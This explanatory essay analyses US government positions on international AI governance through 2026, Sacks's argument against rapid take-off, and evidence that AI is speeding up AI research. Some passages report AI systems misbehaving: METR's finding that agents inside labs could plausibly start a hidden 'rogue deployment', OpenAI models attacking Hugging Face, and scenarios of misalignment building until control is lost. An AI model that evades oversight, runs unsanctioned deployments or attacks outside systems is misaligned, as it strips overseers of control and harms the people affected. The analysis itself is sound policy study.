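The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors and no routine way of checking whether members comply. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of American laboratories and companies. Compliance is hard to verify because the same equipment and organisms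 can be used to make vaccines or weapons.

Trump did not explain how AI would help. A system might search scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and DNA orders for signs of a hidden weapons programme. This could make some checks cheaper and less intrusive than laboratory inspections, but member states would still have to agree on what data to share and who could see the results. They would also need to trust the AI, and a government accused of cheating would have an incentive to say the AI was wrong.

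Trump's proposal would have used AI to police biology, and it would have required nothing new of AI developers. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the reasons Kratsios gave a day later. Verification requires outsiders to examine what a country is doing and judge whether it has kept its word, which intrudes on sovereignty far more than a yearly discussion in Geneva. It also needs a central organisation to collect and assess the evidence.

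The administration could apparently accept some loss of sovereignty and more bureaucracy when it believed in the danger, so the strength of these objections depended on the size of the threat. A government that thought losing control of AI was as realistic as a biological attack would have had the same reason to look for a way of verifying limits on AI.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026, and Kratsios led the American delegation. He welcomed the change in the meetings' name from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", but suspected it was largely cosmetic. This time he named the UN's Global Dialogue as one of too many forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said, adding that the administration had already said this many times.

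He gave a fuller argument than he had in New York. He said AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He preferred rules for particular uses and industries, built on existing law. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance if fearful countries had not left it undeveloped for decades. He told the other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

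According to that last line, an agreement without force is pointless, and one with force takes away a country's freedom. But the same could be said of any agreement between states, including the trade deals that the administration was negotiating. Governments accept limits on themselves because they get limits on others in return. Whether other countries' restraint on AI would be worth having depends on whether a dangerous model built in one country could hurt people elsewhere. Local governance is enough if the harm stays local, but a system that escapes its developer's control and spreads through the internet would not stay in one country.

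Kratsios's nuclear comparison left out the international agency that inspects nuclear material. Governments that built nuclear power stations also created this agency, and it probably made many countries feel safer about their neighbours' reactors. In 2025 Guterres had cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as examples of countries agreeing on rules for technologies that could have destabilised their societies.

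### Sovereignty through American exports

Kratsios offered other countries what he called real AI sovereignty, which meant owning and using the best technology for the benefit of their people. In practice, he wanted them to build on the American "stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country.

To help, he announced an initiative to integrate foreign companies into American systems and new financing for poorer countries from several American agencies and a World Bank fund. He also announced a "Tech Prosperity Corps", which would send technically skilled Peace Corps volunteers to help public services adopt AI. He said of American data centres, "They build it; it's yours." He also announced work on industry-led standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

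The offer was serious, and probably more useful to many of the governments in the room than another declaration, but it was also a way to set rules abroad. CSIS notes that Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports aimed at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Kratsios told the summit that the United States wanted to work with local technology "rather than imposing global standards". But a country that builds its public services on American models gets the safeguards and limits that the models' developers chose.

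It also depends on the American government. Four months after the speech, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models for about two weeks. A data centre in another country would have kept running, but a hospital or ministry that relied on one of those models would have had to switch to a different one. Most countries were therefore choosing between international rules, over which they would have a small say, and American rules, over which they would have none.

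### The declaration that the United States signed

The United States nevertheless signed the New Delhi declaration, along with China, Britain and more than 80 other countries. Its themes were similar to those in Paris: wider access to AI, social benefits, skills for workers and systems that use less energy.

In New Delhi, they proposed to act on this differently than in Paris, where they had reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's Global Dialogue and made international governance one of their six priorities. They now spoke of cooperation that respects national sovereignty. On security, they recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry and of policies that enable innovation. They presented the accompanying projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, as voluntary and non-binding. The title no longer included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American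 officials had reportedly disliked.

American negotiators may have asked for these phrases or found nothing in them to object to. Either way, the comparison supports press reports from Paris that the problem had been the wording on multilateral governance. Concern about access and energy use evidently did not deter the Americans, at least when the text did not tie it to international oversight.

The text was also almost "purely symbolic", so Kratsios's delegation joined the kind of effort he had advised others to avoid. The signature means as little for AI safety as one in Paris did, because a government could sign the text without accepting that loss of control was a risk.

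### Helberg's distinction

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told an Atlantic Council event that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. The administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

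Helberg's distinction between governing bodies and "real-world harms" is reasonable. Two countries can warn each other about a cyberattack without agreeing on what AI is for. When cooperation covers a narrower subject, it is also easier to tell whether it works and harder for anyone to add unrelated demands.

"Supranational", however, normally describes a body whose decisions bind member states even if they voted against them, as the EU's do in some areas. The UN's panel and dialogue have no such power, so Helberg's objection, taken literally, doesn't apply to them. Cooperation on specific harms also needs some organisation, because somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, who receives the warning, and what they may do with it.

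The emphasis on real-world harms, like CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks", also gives priority, without a supporting argument, to dangers that have already appeared. These include cyberattacks and deepfakes, which happen every day. An AI system breaking into computers on its own would presumably qualify only after it had happened.

At a summit in Washington on 25 June, Helberg unveiled the United States' own international text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which more than 20 countries supported. He said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through that of restriction, and should not try to control every layer of the technology within their own borders. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that "we must dispel the myth" of global governance developing in the UN or in China's planned World Artificial Intelligence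 Cooperation Organisation, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

The administration was therefore willing to coordinate AI policy among many countries, as long as the aim was fewer restrictions. China also pursued coordination on its own terms. It launched its organisation in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

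### A channel with China

In September 2026 Trump rejected international control of AI and made an AI agreement with China in the same week. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he had renamed "super intelligence". He compared people who said AI might kill everyone to those who had made alarming predictions about global warming. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't tell us much about a different danger, and the people who study loss of control over AI are mostly not the people who study the climate.

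The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and set up a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted incidents reported quickly and shared. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that only a few well-funded companies can easily meet the demands of the wider safety regime they favour, which includes extensive testing and a coordinated pace.

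Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. He said that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's requests for help with the defence, so the team used an open Chinese model. His account is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models, but it also describes AI systems attacking an outside company, so it does not make the risk that worried Amodei look smaller.

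On the morning of 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control".

Days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, though American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva on the subject in May 2024, under President Biden.

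At the summit, the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". But the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the terms "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and does not mention a new name. On substance, the two accounts match almost word for word.

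Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Some compared the channel to the telephone link between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. Such a link is most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American power grid without anyone's instruction, Beijing could explain that before Washington retaliated.

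For the channel to work, the company would have to notice what its agent was doing and tell its government, the government would have to admit it to a rival, and the rival would have to believe it. The channel doesn't give either country a way to check the other's reports, and neither country promised to limit what its companies build. It can reduce the harm from an incident between two states that still control most of their systems, but it doesn't make such incidents less likely.

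Even this worried parts of the administration. Kratsios wrote that the United States was willing to discuss superintelligence with other countries, but that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". The American government had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the agreement, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

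Roytburg saw a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The two can be compatible, since a country can refuse to slow down or share technology and still want a phone line. But officials would have little reason to want the line if they believed that fears about AI were a hoax, as Trump suggested on the 26th. Bessent, at least, must have thought that serious incidents were possible.

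Analysts who spoke to ABC News expected only modest steps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### The Paris Call and Shenzhen

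On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together a smaller group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

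Only six governments signed the Paris Call, so the missing American signature is weak evidence of opposition, unlike the open refusal in February 2025. The Call's contents were also close to what Washington had already accepted. Its own June order had set up voluntary testing before release, and it had just agreed with China to exchange warnings about incidents. If American officials did decide against the Call, it is unlikely that they found its demands too heavy.

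Ten days later, Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

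But Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). He gave no details. Two months earlier he had called the Justice Department America's only guardrail, so this was a change, though perhaps only in wording. Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included the agreement on human involvement in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

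If the two leaders did agree on that, it goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a list in seconds. And because the promise is unwritten, neither side has a text to cite if the other breaks it.

### What separated the accepted agreements from the refused ones

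| Proposal | Who takes part | What it asks for | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | Reports and a yearly discussion | Let them pass in 2025, voted against the panel's members in 2026 |
| AI verification for the Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty members | Checks on a ban that already exists | Proposed it |
| New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries | Voluntary projects | Signed |
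| Declaration on AI Opportunity | More than 20 countries | Fewer restrictions on AI | Launched it |
| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Talks and warnings | Agreed |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing where appropriate, shared alerts | Did not sign |

Legal force does not explain which international efforts the United States opposed. It voted against the UN panel, which can't bind anyone, but Trump offered to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty.

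The subject under discussion better explains the American position. American officials accepted cooperation on biological weapons, cyberattacks and incidents between states, where the threat usually comes from people or governments, but were hostile to forums that treated AI itself as the danger. However, the channel for incidents between states could also cover an AI system that acts on its own, and Trump accepted a dialogue with China that is explicitly about risks.

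Control over the agenda probably best explains which international efforts Washington accepted and which it opposed. It could lead the effort on biological weapons, choose the members of its own declaration and talk to China bilaterally. But it has only one vote in the General Assembly, and a permanent body can take up new subjects after governments create it. The New Delhi declaration is consistent with this explanation because it did not tie the signatories to any such body. Kratsios expressed the same fear when he warned about dialogue that drifts.

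This position is coherent, and it does not depend on believing that advanced AI is safe. Someone very worried about loss of control might still prefer direct talks between the United States and China, which together control most frontier AI, to a debate among 193 governments. But they would want much more from the talks. None of the six proposals in the table would have stopped a company from training or releasing a model, so the administration has not yet had to say whether it would accept a verified limit on both countries. The channel it did accept is used only after something has gone wrong, and it helps only if people can still fix the problem.

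## The assumption that no AI system would suddenly pull ahead

The incident channel with China, like most of what the Trump administration accepted on AI, is for responding to problems after they appear. This approach is easier to defend if AI improves gradually and several companies stay roughly level. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, argued that both had happened. His description of the market has held up well, but his conclusion about self-improving AI has not.

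### Sacks's argument

Sacks published his argument on X on Saturday 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported it as a declaration that the "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a disaster, had been wrong. The full text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, an approving post on an economics blog. It was a social media post rather than a government document, but no other senior official had explained so fully why the administration dismissed these fears. The argument has four steps:

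1. Predictions of disaster depend on a rapid take-off, a sudden rise in capability in which an AI system improves itself and leaves rivals behind.
2. In fact the leading models cluster around similar benchmark scores, and companies keep leapfrogging each other, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".
3. No take-off is therefore happening, and "the Doomer narratives were wrong".
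4. Several strong competitors keep one another in check, so nobody ends up with all the power.

Sacks took the last step of his argument from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant machine. Sacks counted five major American companies at the frontier but did not name them. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found eight he might have meant. Sacks also expected power to spread further through open models, which he said offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. His additional claim that models cannot set their own objectives concerns control rather than competition.

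Sacks feared most that a single dominant AI company might join forces with the state to censor and control people. Competition is a sensible remedy for that, whatever one thinks about the risk of machines escaping control.

He cautioned that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. The first caveat fits poorly with his verdict that the doomers "were wrong". Most of them had made predictions about later years, which could not be refuted by what had not happened by August 2025. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a critical essay from September 2025, compares this reasoning to deciding in February 2020 that the November 2019 warnings about Covid were a false alarm because nobody you know has caught it. According to the same essay, another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, had gone further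 than Sacks and said that the imminent arrival of AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had been "disproven".

### Whether fears of disaster need a take-off

Sacks fairly described one well-known account of AI disaster, in which a single system improves itself so quickly that nobody can oppose it. The first International AI Safety Report also partly supports his view, because its experts doubted that AI could escape control within several years unless it advanced extremely fast.

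But those experts were talking about the speed of progress, not one developer's lead over the others. A system could escape control even if three competitors had equally good models.

In one scenario Anthropic has described, AI systems develop their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that rare cases of misalignment could then build up, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The scenario doesn't require Anthropic to be ahead, and it could happen at several companies in the same year.

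### Clustering and speed

Five companies can stay close together in capabilities while all of them improve faster, so clustering does not rule out a take-off, which is partly a matter of speed.

AI progress had already sped up when Sacks wrote. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, sixteen months before his post. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between March 2025 and March 2026, the record ECI score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and then back to OpenAI. No new record beat the previous one by as much as three points, which is the leapfrogging Sacks described, but the record rose by about 14 points in those eleven months.

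Sacks could reply that he was writing about self-improvement, not speed in general. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. People were still doing nearly all the research. If companies' AI systems were doing much to improve their successors, the company with the best AI would likely pull away. The leaders had not pulled away by August 2025, so AI was probably contributing little to its own improvement.

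This is a good argument about August 2025, but it is weak evidence about later years. A feedback loop is weak until AI can do a substantial share of the research, so companies would be clustered together before then whether or not one later pulled ahead. The gap in performance can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose a company is three months behind the leader. If both gain 15 points a year, it trails by just under four points. If both speed up to 30 points a year, it trails by seven and a half. In a true take-off, three months could bring more progress than the whole previous decade.

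Companies might instead stay close because they copy each other's ideas, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips. This would slow a company that began to pull ahead, which supports Sacks's argument. But if one company discovered a way to make AI self-improvement easier, the others would get it too.

### Losing control without a leader

In the first half of 2026 METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). The finding was cautious, and METR was not describing a catastrophe. But the four companies were competitors of the kind Sacks had in mind, and competition between them had not removed the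 risk.

Srinivasan's balance of power suggests a better defence of Sacks, which is that clustering limits the damage. An AI system that escapes will face similarly capable systems working for people who want to stop it. Hugging Face, for example, used an open Chinese model against OpenAI's attacking models. If one company had been years ahead, the defenders might have had no adequate model to use. The extreme scenario, in which a machine overpowers humanity, does seem to require an AI much stronger than everything opposing it.

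Sacks was right that a large lead would make loss of control more dangerous. How reassuring a small lead is depends on whether defence is about as easy as attack, and whether the defenders' AI systems do what the defenders want. Defence may be about as easy as attack for some hacking, but it probably isn't for a new disease, because an equally capable AI cannot vaccinate a population overnight. And because companies train their models in similar ways, the defenders' systems could have similar faults to the attacking ones and be unreliable too.

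### What competitors can check

A balance of power normally exists between parties that control their own forces. If one company tries to overcharge or censor its users, they can switch to another. Competition can restrain conduct that a company chooses and its customers can see, but a rival has no direct way to improve a developer's control over its own AI system.

Rival developers do help with safety indirectly. They look for and publicise each other's faults, and a company whose product misbehaves in public loses business. With several developers, there is also a better chance that one finds a safer method and the others copy it, whereas a monopoly would have less reason to look for one.

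The agents METR studied, however, were working inside the companies, where no customers could notice a fault. Competition may make such faults more likely, because a company in a close race loses ground if it spends two months investigating odd behaviour in an internal model. Sacks's remedy for concentrated power is therefore not a remedy for loss of control, though he wrote as if a single fact about the market had settled both.

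### AI-led research at Anthropic

Take-off stories assume that AI will do AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

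The figure is the share of work that Claude led, as rated by Anthropic's own models, with people still supervising. It does not show whether the research went faster or whether Claude led the parts that mattered most. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain very little if they were all routine. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-improvement was a doomer fantasy.

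METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The uncertainty is large, with the speed estimate ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

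Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion either, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

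If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by far more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. (Cotra is on METR's staff but had no part in the Anthropic project and saw only the public version.) Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally,

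algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental computing)

so tripling the left side with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easy ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Their impressions are weak evidence by themselves, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed weights.

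Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main dispute is whether it compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the first link but only slightly strengthens the second, because experiments need chips as well as labour, and a chip shortage could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

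The best case for Sacks now is probably that AI helps to build AI, but computing power limits the pace and people remain involved. That is a much weaker claim than his original one, that the world was seeing "the opposite" of self-improvement. He also cannot fairly accuse the other side of a failed prediction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the doubling several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid take-off, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

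### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second kind of evidence, on how well its models predict text after pretraining and before any further training. The measure, pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the numbers would help competitors but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

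*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

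This does not mean that AI was improving seven times faster. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which produced most of the gains before 2026. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The slow early slope therefore greatly understates progress in those years and makes any later improvement look dramatic.

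The cause of the bend is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. If so, the drop reflects OpenAI catching up with its own plans and should level off. This explanation seems at least as plausible as self-improvement, because the change began in February, when by Anthropic's estimate its own AI was leading under 1% of its research.

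Two broad capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no such break. On 5 December, METR suggested as a hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data are therefore the weakest of the 2026 evidence for a take-off, although the ratio of seven is the most striking number.

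The companies take the possibility seriously. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit but writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Both companies gave their competitors information that they normally keep secret, which is a strange way to seek an advantage, though Sacks might suspect regulatory capture here too.

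### How close the developers remain

No company came closer to suddenly pulling ahead than Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's published graph, puts the model at about 161 on the company's version of the ECI, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

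According to the same analysis, the jump may have been temporary because Mythos Preview apparently belonged to a new and larger class of model, and Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. Even at face value, the lead was small. OpenAI's best public model had scored 158.6 on Epoch AI's index in March, so if the two scales match, Mythos Preview was ahead by two or three points.

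The lead did not last, either. In mid-November two models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places on the index. Epoch AI also gave them real tasks from its own work, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind.

METR's work at Anthropic contains a hint that the company was starting to move faster than the field. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two more mundane explanations that METR offered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

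Except for METR's, all these comparisons are between models the public can see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

### Which parts of the post have held

| Claim in August 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
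|---|---|
| Leading models cluster | Still true of released models |
| Companies leapfrog each other | Still true; Anthropic and OpenAI share the top of the index |
| No company has a monopoly | Still true |
| Open models will have a major role | Largely true, though they trail by some months |
| Self-improvement is not happening | No longer tenable; AI leads part of the research and has probably sped it up |
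| Predictions of disaster were wrong | Not settled, since most concerned later years |

Sacks was right that the leading AI companies were close together, and he judged the industry better than anyone who expected one company to be far ahead by the end of 2026. But this closeness did not support the conclusion he drew from it, because AI began to speed up AI research while the companies stayed close.

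His caveat that things could change deserves more weight than he gave it. If the absence of a take-off is a reason not to restrict AI, the government needs to know if one begins. Benchmarks for released models would reveal it late, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump ended, applied while developers were still planning a training run. Trump's voluntary review applies only before a release, so a company need never show officials a model it keeps for its own research.

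## The assumption that people can direct and correct AI as it develops

Early warning of a take-off would matter less if people could keep AI systems under control however fast they improved. In 2025, American officials mostly assumed that people could. They argued for this openly in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower AI development.

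Their case combines three claims: AI is a tool with no aims of its own, its faults will show while people can still fix them, and a president or a company can stop a system that goes wrong. Someone could accept any one and reject the other two. A computer worm, for example, has no aims, but its author usually can't stop it once it has spread. And a company that could shut down any of its models in seconds might still not notice that one needed shutting down.

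### Where officials made each claim

David Sacks made the claim about tools in the August 2025 post, reproduced by Marginal Revolution, in which he declared the doomers wrong. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", which is the score a system works to maximise. Sacks was writing about jobs there. He thought people would still have to supply the context, prompt the model heavily, check its output and repeat the process, so AI would help workers more than it replaced them. But in a post against predictions of disaster, the remark also suggests that AI can't turn against people because it can't choose its own goals.

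The investor Marc Andreessen had drawn that conclusion explicitly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody because it isn't alive. Sacks did not cite the essay, so their views may be similar only because the idea was common among technology investors.

Vance most clearly stated the second idea, that governments can wait and fix faults as they appear. After the White House meeting with technology executives on 29 September 2026, he said, "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," meaning mainly competition and product liability, "and if it doesn't work in the future, then build it out from there" (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)). Michael Kratsios had taken a similar position in New Delhi, where he preferred industry-specific rules built on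 existing law. A government can only learn from a failure that it notices and survives, so both men implied that faults would show in time.

Trump made the third claim on 14 September, when he also said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). On a podcast that week, Vance told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)).

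| Subject | What officials stated | What they only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | AI models do not set their own objectives (Sacks, August 2025) | A system without its own aims cannot escape control |
| Faults | Existing safeguards come first, and new rules follow if they fail (Vance, September 2026) | Failures will be visible in time and small enough to recover from |
| Stopping | The government has power over AI companies, and developers should stop if they are building something dangerous (Trump and Vance, September 2026) | Someone will know when to stop, and the system will still be within reach |

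Most of the reassurance rested on claims that nobody argued for. Trump told an audience of technology executives by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Vance said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that this was "just not gonna happen". Neither gave a reason in the reported remarks. Sacks attributed people's fear to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", but a movement's funding does not show that its claims are wrong.

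Vance was more generous about Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Everyone he knew had told him that Amodei's fears were sincere and had nothing to do with regulatory capture. If so, critics have to answer Amodei's warning, not just question his motives.

### How well anyone understands the models

The administration had taken a much less confident view in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, which stated that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the plan, technologists know broadly how language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which can make a particular system's behaviour hard to predict. The plan also warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", as Bullock noted. Sacks had helped produce the plan, and he published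 his post about the doomers 17 days after its release.

The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can be unpredictable and still follow instructions. People can also rely on something without understanding how it works. Doctors could prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism because they had long experience of its effects on patients. But developers replace frontier models every few months and put them to new uses, so nobody has comparable experience of how they behave. An official who accepts that a given model's behaviour is hard to predict has little basis for ruling out a particular kind of behaviour.

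In response, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for research on understanding and controlling models, which it justified by national security needs, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The government's web page for the plan lists this research under the first pillar, on innovation, alongside items such as support for manufacturing. The administration thus treated poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to adopting it rather than a reason to limit it. A commentary in Insurance Journal complained that the plan did not consider how much worse the problem might become with systems more capable than people.

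The government seems to have held several views at once. The plan treated control as an unsolved research problem that deserved public money, while Trump and Sacks treated the fear of losing control as a hoax or a false narrative. Vance was somewhere in between. He dismissed Skynet, but in the same remarks he named hacking as the most obvious danger of frontier models and said that careful regulations "can actually make us safer".

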